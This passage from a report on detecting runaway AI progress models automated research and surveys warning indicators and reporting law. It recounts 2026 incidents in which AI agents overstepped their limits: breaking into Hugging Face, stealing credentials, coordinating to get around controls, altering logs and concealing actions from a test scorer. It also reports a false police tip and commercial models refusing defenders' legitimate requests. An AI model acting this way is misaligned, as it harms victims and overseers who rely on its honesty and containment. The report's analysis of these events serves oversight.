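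The supplement reaches that result by a different method. It averages the estimates for the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *k* = 0.39. Each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, and after nine doublings, or about 17 months, the pace has risen slightly more than tenfold. Putting the same numbers into the formula gives the table below.

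| Months since AI took over all research | Pace compared with the start | Months left until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17.1 |
| 6.3 | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 12.5 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 14.3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 15.5 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 17.1 | 10 | 0 |

When the alarm goes off, most of the time has already passed, but software quality has risen only about sixfold. It rises another 62-fold in the following 7.6 months.

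Officials would want to confirm that the doubling was real before acting. If that took three months, the pace would be almost triple and they would have 4.6 months left. If it took six months, they would have less than two months left.

A threshold already in use shows how a sensible definition can leave too little time to respond. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) quotes it from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities: compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Suppose a rule of this kind were applied to the model by checking whether the past twelve months contained two years' worth of progress at the starting pace. This would first be true after 14.3 months. By then the current pace would be four times the starting pace, and the tenfold rise would be 2.8 months away. The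 ordinary institutions in the time budget, which needed 120 days to verify, decide and act, would be too late.

An alarm at one and a half times the starting pace would leave almost eleven months but give more false alarms. The pace of AI progress is hard to measure even to within a factor of two. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Expressed as growth rates, the fastest of these declines is about three times the slowest, so the choice of test can change the measured pace by more than the doubling the alarm is supposed to detect.

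These figures come from a model that leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also holds *r* constant, although *r* must eventually fall below 1 as progress approaches physical limits. The value λ = 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 1 and β still at 1.01, the acceleration disappears. If λ is 1 but *r* stays at about 1.39, the tenfold rise takes 23 months, and about ten of those months remain after the alarm.

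The model also measures time only from the point when AI does all of the research. Companies are automating research piece by piece, so the pace might begin to rise earlier and give a longer warning. Finally, a tenfold pace is just a convenient marker, and the point of no return could come before it, after it, or not at all.

### Why the loop might settle down

Taken literally, the model implies an infinite pace after 19 months, which nobody expects to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, examines what such models leave out and focuses on what he calls the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes.

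The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but a company improves its AI in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite too, however fast the improvements grow. The model's infinite pace would require steps that shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If computers that do their own research double in speed after two years, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

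Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and developing a better method for a model's main training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. He therefore considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in AI research, then settle at a faster but steady rate, and eventually level off.

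The start of an acceleration looks much the same whether the pace of AI research will settle at three times today's or at a hundred times, which matters for any alarm meant to catch a runaway early. Ord shows that one can't tell from returns measured over a finite period whether a process will explode. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not prove that it will. But even if the pace levelled off at a hundred times today's, a society might be unable to cope.

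The steps also make the warning harder to interpret. In the model, software improves 62-fold in the 7.6 months between the doubling and the tenfold rise. If every improvement needed a new three-month training run, only two runs would fit in that time, and each new model would have to be about eight times better than the last. Observers would have two data points to base their decision on. If the improvements came from shorter loops, there would be more data, but mostly inside the company. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training and for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models practise on tasks a computer can check.

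### Fourteen indicators

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators of how far companies have automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether people can still supervise the work. Generation time is not one of them.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tests | How well AI does research tasks alone | Companies, outside testers | Real research is messier, and models may have seen the answers in training |
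| Comparisons with people | Whether AI alone beats people or mixed teams | Companies, some outside researchers | The result depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| Staged sabotage | How often supervisors catch an AI told to sabotage research | Companies | It doesn't show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | Tendencies to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Companies, outside testers | A model may recognise the test and behave better |
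| Efficiency | How much less computing power the same score needs each year | Companies, with outside estimates | Gains can come from larger training runs instead of AI research |
| Staff surveys | How much faster staff think AI makes them | Companies | People misjudge their own productivity |
| Major decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Companies | Staff may play down AI's influence |
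| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research and on checking AI's work | Companies | A change may reflect new priorities |
| Defects | Share of AI's work with errors, and how long people took to find them | Companies | Existing checks may suit human errors better |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Companies | An AI that avoids detection keeps the count low |
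| Staff numbers | How many researchers there are, and how their performance differs | Companies, partly public | People may become more valuable shortly before full automation |
| Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, internal AI work and customers | Companies, with rough outside estimates | More efficient models need less power for the same work |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies | It also rises with chip prices |
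| Permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking |

Several indicators are more useful together. A rise in internal AI work could mean that a company is growing, but automation is a more likely explanation if internal work grows much faster than the computing power customers use. More AI involvement in major decisions would be more worrying if the defect rate were also rising.

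Chan, Padarath and colleagues acknowledge that many of the indicators lag because they measure automation that has already happened. They also warn that automating the last task that depends on people could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the indicators. To see why, suppose as a simplification that AI does some share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does 26% of the work, research goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. At 50% it goes twice as fast, and at 90% ten times. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed to twenty times, while going from 0% to 5% raises it by only about 5%.

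*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction. It suggests that once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners should revise any strategy that assumes advanced AI is far away. In the simplified calculation, the pace of research also doubles at the halfway point. The report recommends tracking several indicators in real time, more as financial traders do, because annual assessments would be too slow if AI develops quickly.

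### What the figures show so far

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic published this second measure in September and noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

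The share of research work that AI completes is more informative than the share of code it writes, because writing code is only one part of research. Even so, an AI may complete a quarter of the work without speeding up research by much, if people still do the slowest steps. Such figures also depend on how the company counts. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) records that by January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the share of internal code written by AI at about 90%. This is hard to reconcile with "over 80%" four months later, unless the two figures count different things.

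In September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an automated research intern by that month. By this it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 model fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

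Outside tests are reaching the limit of what they can measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The longest tasks in the test take a person 16 hours, and METR does not consider its estimates reliable beyond that. In May 2026 it listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". A model that could work alone for a week and one that could work alone for a month might both get this result. The test would therefore miss an acceleration among the most capable models, where acceleration matters most.

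The trend before the ceiling is also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but have doubled about every three months since 2024. An alarm set to go off when the rate of progress doubled would already have done so. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, a 1.75-fold acceleration that would not have triggered the alarm. In either case, the change began when AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so automated AI research can hardly explain all of it.

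A sudden rise in the time horizon could also be a false alarm. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures. If a model became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still be poor at learning new things or having original ideas. The same results plotted as a success rate would approach 100%.

An economic analysis by Cunningham and colleagues in July 2026 comes closest to measuring the strength of the feedback loop directly. They looked for the point at which AI can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. So the feedback loop exists, but it was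 probably still too weak to sustain itself. The estimate relies on data about research inside AI companies, and Chan and colleagues want the companies to disclose more of it, including how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour.

### The same data read by sceptics

Sceptics accept most of these figures. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together researchers, forecasters, officials and company staff to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views were split between those who expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI and those who expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Some observers see AI tools as a continuation of older ones, such as modern programming languages or spreadsheets.

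Evidence from everyday work supports both groups. A successful researcher at the workshop had seen AI finish well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. But a study from 2025 found that AI tools can slow down experienced programmers, and Chan and colleagues cite research showing that AI's success on programming tests does not necessarily make real work more productive.

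Sceptics mainly argue that research goes only as fast as its slowest necessary step. If AI writes all the code but experiments still have to wait for computing power, most of the time saved on coding is spent waiting. A rise in Anthropic's figures from 1% to 26%, or even to 80%, would then be compatible with little acceleration in research. People who expect a runaway acceleration answer that AI will take over the remaining steps too, and that better software will reduce the computing power experiments need.

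In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

Toner and colleagues doubt that more data will settle the dispute, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks good research ideas are the bottleneck will not change their mind when AI writes more code. It may therefore be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. Toner and colleagues still want better indicators. Participants disagreed about how likely an explosion is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

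Data on the pace of progress could change minds in both groups. The sceptics have a strong case if AI takes over most research tasks and the pace stays the same, but a weak one if the pace doubles while the numbers of researchers and chips barely change. Unfortunately, this test is clearest only after more than half of the time in the model has passed.

### What outsiders would see

Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. According to Toner and colleagues, AI research could therefore accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. Outsiders comparing released models would miss the important changes, because those would be in models they had not seen.

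When a company releases a product, customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors take it apart, all of which produces evidence the company does not control. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only inside a company produces no such evidence. Such a model may also have fewer safeguards and more access than the public version, and might be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

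Kwon and Casper examined how three laws and one federal proposal dealt with companies' internal use of AI models as of January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, address it most directly. They require large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must also review their assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. Regulators don't receive the underlying test results and can't independently check the summaries.

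Research could speed up a lot between quarterly reports. In the model above, a company could report that its pace had just doubled, and by the next report it would have almost tripled. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single day's change seemed worth reporting.

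The European Union's AI Act probably covers most internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for itself. But the company must submit detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when it places the model on the market. Before then, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. In the United States, a proposed federal law would let the government request a developer's code, training data and model weights. However, the government could block only the model's release to outsiders, and officials would first have to know which company to ask.

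These rules deal mainly with dangers and accidents. California requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York within 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A research team working twice as fast as it did last year does not count as an incident. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover automated AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

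Outsiders could notice some signs of a runaway acceleration. They can estimate how a company uses its computing power from its publicly reported spending, count its researchers on LinkedIn, and measure how much each released model improves on the one before. But a company's growth or recent fundraising could produce many of the same signs, and a company that kept its best models to itself would hide the most useful evidence.

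The company's own staff would be much better placed to see an acceleration, if anyone there compiled the figures. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention, and that figures on computing power are commercially sensitive. California's law requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, and protects those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with a different job who noticed that training cycles had shrunk from months to weeks might not be covered.

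## How quickly have AI agents acting outside their limits been detected?

An AI agent that breaks its operator's limits should be easier to notice than a rise in the pace of research, because it acts at specific times and computers record most of what it does. In 2026, agents from several companies broke their limits. In the best-documented case, the victim shut the agents out after about two days, and the company running them took another week to realize they were its own. Other cases took months to come to light.

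These months can consist of a detection delay, from the agent's action until someone notices it, and a disclosure delay, from then until the company tells the people affected or the public. A long detection delay leaves everyone less time to respond, while a long disclosure delay mainly hurts people outside the company, such as a victim who needs to replace stolen passwords.

### What the monitoring schemes would see

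*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, was an early proposal for reporting AI models' dangerous abilities rather than their dangerous acts. It asked the US Congress to set up a reporting chain. "Finders", such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers, would report that a model could, for example, help someone develop a biological weapon. A "coordinator" in the Commerce Department would sort the reports and pass them to "defenders", the companies and agencies able to respond. The coordinating office would have 15 staff and an initial budget of $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.

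Kraprayoon and colleagues deliberately left out incidents because they wanted defenders to be warned before one happened. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the limits of this approach. OpenAI already knew that its agents were good at breaking into computers and was running the test to find out how good. A report on this ability would have been correct and might have led to a more secure test, but nobody would have learned from it that the agents were inside another company's systems that weekend.

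*AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes borrowing a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Analysts first list the behaviours that would point to a loss of control, then look for documented cases and use that evidence to set a warning level. The list has seven entries: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training, and gradual drift in behaviour.

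| Level | What analysts have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the seven behaviours |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more of the behaviours in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
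| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale, which works best when the effects of a test are confined to the test. The agents were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But they took credentials without permission, coordinated to get around controls, and altered records of their actions. Analysts could count this as three of the behaviours in a single case, with concealment and a real victim, which suggests level 4.

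The levels also rise as cases accumulate, which suits a gradual loss of control, the kind the Institute for Security and Technology considers most likely. But if a failure went from level 1 to level 5 over a weekend, analysts would have no time to report the levels in between.

The US government's advice is more practical. On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (the NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives companies ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because a recent executive order told US agencies to, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. Their "SI agents" include agents that companies already use.

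NIST, NSA and CISA count an agent's action as a control incident only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys commands that a criminal hid in a web page, this is an attack and doesn't count. An agent can cause a control incident without breaking into any computer, for example by making a payment without permission. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

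According to a summary in the National Law Review, companies should detect incidents by monitoring the model's reasoning and outputs, the software around the model, the machine it runs on, and the network. They should also plant decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, keep agents away from the monitoring systems, and assume that a model's output may contain an attack on the monitor. The July incident shows why these precautions are needed, because the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security-monitoring tool, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

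A company that followed this advice would have a good chance of seeing an agent leave its test environment, but it might still miss an agent misusing its legitimate access. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the agencies for leaving out the accounts, permissions and access tokens that deployed agents act through. The piece also points out that the advice is mainly for companies that train or test agents, while none of the victims in the incidents it lists was doing either at the time.

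Monitoring so many agents takes more reading than people can do. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests. The agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone, because a monitor closely related to the model it watches may have the same blind spots. After an incident, they therefore want the key facts verified by people and cross-checked by models from a different family.

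### When the duty to report begins

Companies that detect an incident may have to report it to the authorities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, describes incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority of an event that meets set criteria. It distinguishes this from information sharing, the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments.

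California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline that also depends on what the developer knows. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of becoming aware of them.

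All of these rules limit the disclosure delay but not the detection delay. A company that notices nothing for ten weeks has missed none of the deadlines. The rules could even discourage a company from looking, since it has nothing to report until it finds something.

Many control incidents may also fall below the threshold for reporting. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. An agent that breaks into a company's systems and copies data might not meet either definition.

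A separate US rule, under a 2022 law, would collect reports from victims. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. The final rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Two days earlier, CISA had introduced a more detailed voluntary form, partly to help it recognise when seemingly unrelated incidents are connected. This could help with incidents caused by AI agents, because a victim may know about a break-in without knowing whose agent was responsible.

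### The record of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar. The author's own count, which includes other documented cases, is over 80. About half of the incidents reached someone outside the company. The table shows five incidents for which at least part of the delay is known.

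| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When the company linked it to its agents | When the company told others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face) | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents breach an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | The government on 10 September, after 84 days |
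| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | The public on 30 July |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | About 28 September, after 72 days | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Unclear | Unclear | Confirmed in September, after about four months |

The Hugging Face dates come from the two companies involved. The delays for Australia, the police tip and Google come from TechRadar and are less certain. The date of Anthropic's disclosure comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

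The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July, Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. They went from their first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had gained most of their access by the time anyone stopped them. Participants in a NIST workshop had warned that agent failures might unfold faster than people could react, MeriTalk reports.

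Hugging Face detected the attack by using language models to sort through its security data, where a combination of suspicious signals revealed the break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. Staff had first tried leading commercial models, but these blocked requests containing the attackers' commands because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some delay.

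When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's systems. Staff investigated and on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

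OpenAI's technical report makes clear that its internal alarm concerned different activity from the attack, on OpenAI's own systems, and that nobody initially saw a connection to Hugging Face. The company's first public statement, on 21 July, had sounded as if its monitoring had caught the attack, because it said that the security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026).

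OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the break-in, and OpenAI linked the attack to its agents a day later. Faster verification could have saved a day at most, while better detection could have saved more than a week.

The delay is much longer if we count from the first signs of trouble. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the activity that led to the attack began in May, at least seven weeks before the alarm. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

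METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had recorded many of the agents' written reasoning steps, and the investigators later analysed about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI therefore already had much of the evidence during the attack, but its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

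Detection took far longer, 72 days, when a model made by Anthropic sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, so live monitoring evidently didn't work. Hugging Face had specialists and software looking for intruders, whereas a police department receives tips from strangers every day, and one more false tip doesn't stand out. Victims can make up for an AI company's poor monitoring only if the harm looks like something they already guard against.

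The 84-day delay for the Medicare portal includes both detection and reporting. If OpenAI's staff discovered the breach in June, their monitoring worked, but the company took almost three months to tell the Australian government. If they discovered it in early September, they reported it quickly but had missed it since June. Stricter reporting deadlines would help in the first case, and better monitoring in the second. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that it was reviewing its models' wider activity and had found a few accounts that agents had accessed in other tests. It notified Australia 44 days later, which is consistent with either a slow review of old records or a slow decision to tell the government.

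The same uncertainty applies to Google, since a company can know about a breach long before confirming it. Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and Meta disclosed a case in the following weeks. OpenAI's admission may have prompted the other companies to search their records or to disclose what they had already found.

Anthropic's breaches also show why it helps to monitor several things at once. According to TechRadar, the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, but the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A monitor reading only a model's reasoning might have seen an agent attacking what it believed was a practice target, while a record of network traffic would have shown that the target was real.

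Evidence can also be lost during long delays. Organisations typically keep their security logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. If the Australian government did so, it had six days after OpenAI's notice to save its records from the day of the breach. Under the same policy, the companies that Gemini breached would have lost theirs about a month before Google confirmed the incident.

### Why the true delays are probably longer

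The record contains only incidents that someone has found. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. This is a guess, but the number of known cases doesn't rule it out.

Missing cases also make detection look faster than it is. Suppose that 100 incidents happen on the same day and that people take 100 days on average to detect one. If the chance of detection is the same every day, the share still undetected after *t* days is e^(−*t*/100). After 100 days, people have found about 63 of the incidents, with an average delay of 42 days, because the 37 slowest cases are not yet in the statistics. An October count has the same bias, since it could not include an incident from July that stayed hidden until November.

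The missing incidents may be mostly minor, because an agent that crashes a hospital's computers attracts more attention than one that reads a file it shouldn't. But dangerous acts can also be hard to notice. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside server might cause no visible damage for months.

Companies could get better figures by staging escapes. If security staff secretly arranged 50 escapes and the monitors caught 40, the company would know that it had missed a fifth and how long it took to catch the rest. Boettiger and Hastings used the same approach when they tested warning signs on simulated populations whose fate they already knew. The agencies recommend drills and replaying an incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. A replay shows only that the company could now catch the agent from that incident, and staged escapes can test only methods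 the staff have thought of.

The test conditions make it harder to generalise from this incident. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse dangerous requests and switched off the filters it uses in its products. Agents with these safeguards should cause fewer such incidents. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring since July, including of the agents' reasoning, so it may now detect an attack much sooner. However, OpenAI missed the attack even though it was testing whether its agents could break into computers and so had good reason to watch them closely. An office using agents to process invoices will probably watch them less closely.

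The July agents were also easier to catch than an agent trying to hide from people would be. They concealed some of their actions, but mostly from the automated program that scored the test, and they left tens of thousands of messages where OpenAI's staff could have read them. An agent hiding from the staff would have had good reason to write far fewer. OpenAI took eight days to notice the July agents, but a dangerous agent that was more careful might go unnoticed for much longer.

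## Would a warning lead anyone to act?

Even a careful decision-maker will ignore some warnings of rare events, because most of them turn out to be false and responding to them costs money and uses up goodwill. OpenAI's slow response to the early signals before the Hugging Face attack looks careless in hindsight, but a person who receives a warning doesn't yet know whether it is true.

### When it pays to act on an alarm

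Suppose a dangerous event has a 1% chance of happening in any month. An alarm catches 90% of these events, but also goes off in 5% of the months when nothing is wrong. Over 10,000 months, we would expect the following:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months with the event | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Quiet months | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. The alarm is correct in 95% of all months, but so many months are quiet that even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than real ones. Someone in charge of responding would hear an alarm about every 17 months, and there is a 43% chance that the first five, spread over about seven years, would all be false.

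Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that acting would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of acting. The cost arises either way, but acting avoids the loss only if the alarm is real. Acting therefore pays on average if

*p* × *L* > *C*

If a warning has a 15% chance of being right, acting on it is worthwhile only when the loss avoided would be more than about 6.7 times the cost. In an invented example, halting a training run costs a company $500 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the alarm were real. The expected benefit is $1.5 billion, so the company should halt the run. But if halting the run would prevent the damage only one time in four, the expected benefit falls to $375 million, which is less than the cost.

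If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, its expected benefit from acting is about $150 million, so it would lose money by acting even though society would gain. For a catastrophe that could kill millions of people, *L* is so large that acting is worthwhile even if the alarm is very unlikely to be real. A decision-maker who still hesitates probably doubts that the measure would work, or would personally suffer for a false alarm and get no credit for preventing a disaster.

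The starting probability for AI is also unknown. If the event has a 0.1% chance of happening each month instead of 1%, the same alarm is real only 2% of the time; at 5%, it is real 49% of the time. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore reason correctly from the same alarm and reach opposite decisions.

A second alarm would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. If both went off, the probability that the danger is real would rise from 15% in the original example to 77%. But if the failure spreads during the wait for the second alarm, so that acting could avoid only $1 billion of damage instead of $10 billion, the expected benefit of acting falls from $1.5 billion to about $770 million despite the higher probability.

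False alarms also change how people respond to later alarms. In the United States, about three in four tornado warnings have been false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas with different false-alarm rates. After allowing for other differences, a rate one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study didn't observe how people responded to the warnings, but fewer of them probably took shelter where false alarms had been more common. If the staff of an AI company ignored half of their alarms, a system that detects 90% of dangerous events would lead to action in only 45% of them.

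Doubting an alarm can also be the right decision. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflected by clouds had triggered the alarm.

### Does visible harm make people act?

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only after a warning shot, a harmful or alarming AI event that falls short of catastrophe. Unlike a statistical alarm, a visible disaster leaves little doubt that something has gone wrong. The London think tank Chatham House (2026) argues that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow a systemic failure. The 2007–08 financial crisis, for example, led to the Basel III rules for banks. But Chatham House adds that not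 every crisis changes how countries govern a technology, and the best-known cases had very different results.

| Event | What was already in place | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | A UN nuclear agency, but almost no harm outside the plant | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | UN negotiations, and substitutes for the harmful chemicals in development | Binding limits in 1987 |
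| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | The same nuclear agency, with the Soviet Union as a member | Two binding conventions within five months |
| SARS outbreak, 2003 | World Health Organization (WHO) | Stronger health regulations in 2005 |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | The nuclear agency and the conventions from 1986 | A non-binding action plan |
| Ebola epidemic, 2014 | WHO and the regulations from 2005 | Calls for better preparation, no treaty |
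| COVID-19 pandemic, from 2020 | WHO and the same regulations | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without US participation or direct powers of enforcement |

Chernobyl is the most encouraging example because the conventions came so quickly. Radioactive fallout had reached other countries, and its source was clear to everyone. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days after the explosion, before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. The nuclear agency already had experts whom both sides of the Cold War trusted and staff who knew how to draft a treaty. Three Mile Island had exposed problems the United States could fix by itself, so other governments had less reason to negotiate.

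The ozone agreement took longer than it seems. Scientists warned about the chemicals in 1974, and manufacturers lobbied against restrictions for about ten years. The discovery of the hole over Antarctica sped up the process, but by then diplomats had been negotiating for years and the chemical company DuPont was working on substitutes it could sell.

The size of a disaster evidently doesn't determine how governments respond. COVID-19 did enormous harm in almost every country, and an international health body already existed, yet governments competed for vaccines, argued about where the virus came from, and took more than three years to negotiate an agreement.

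We can't tell from seven famous cases which conditions matter most. People remember Chernobyl partly because so much followed from it, so a list of famous disasters overstates how often disasters lead to treaties. Boettiger and Hastings found the same bias in studies that looked only at ecosystems known to have collapsed. Governments have also agreed on rules before anything went badly wrong, as they did for Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967.

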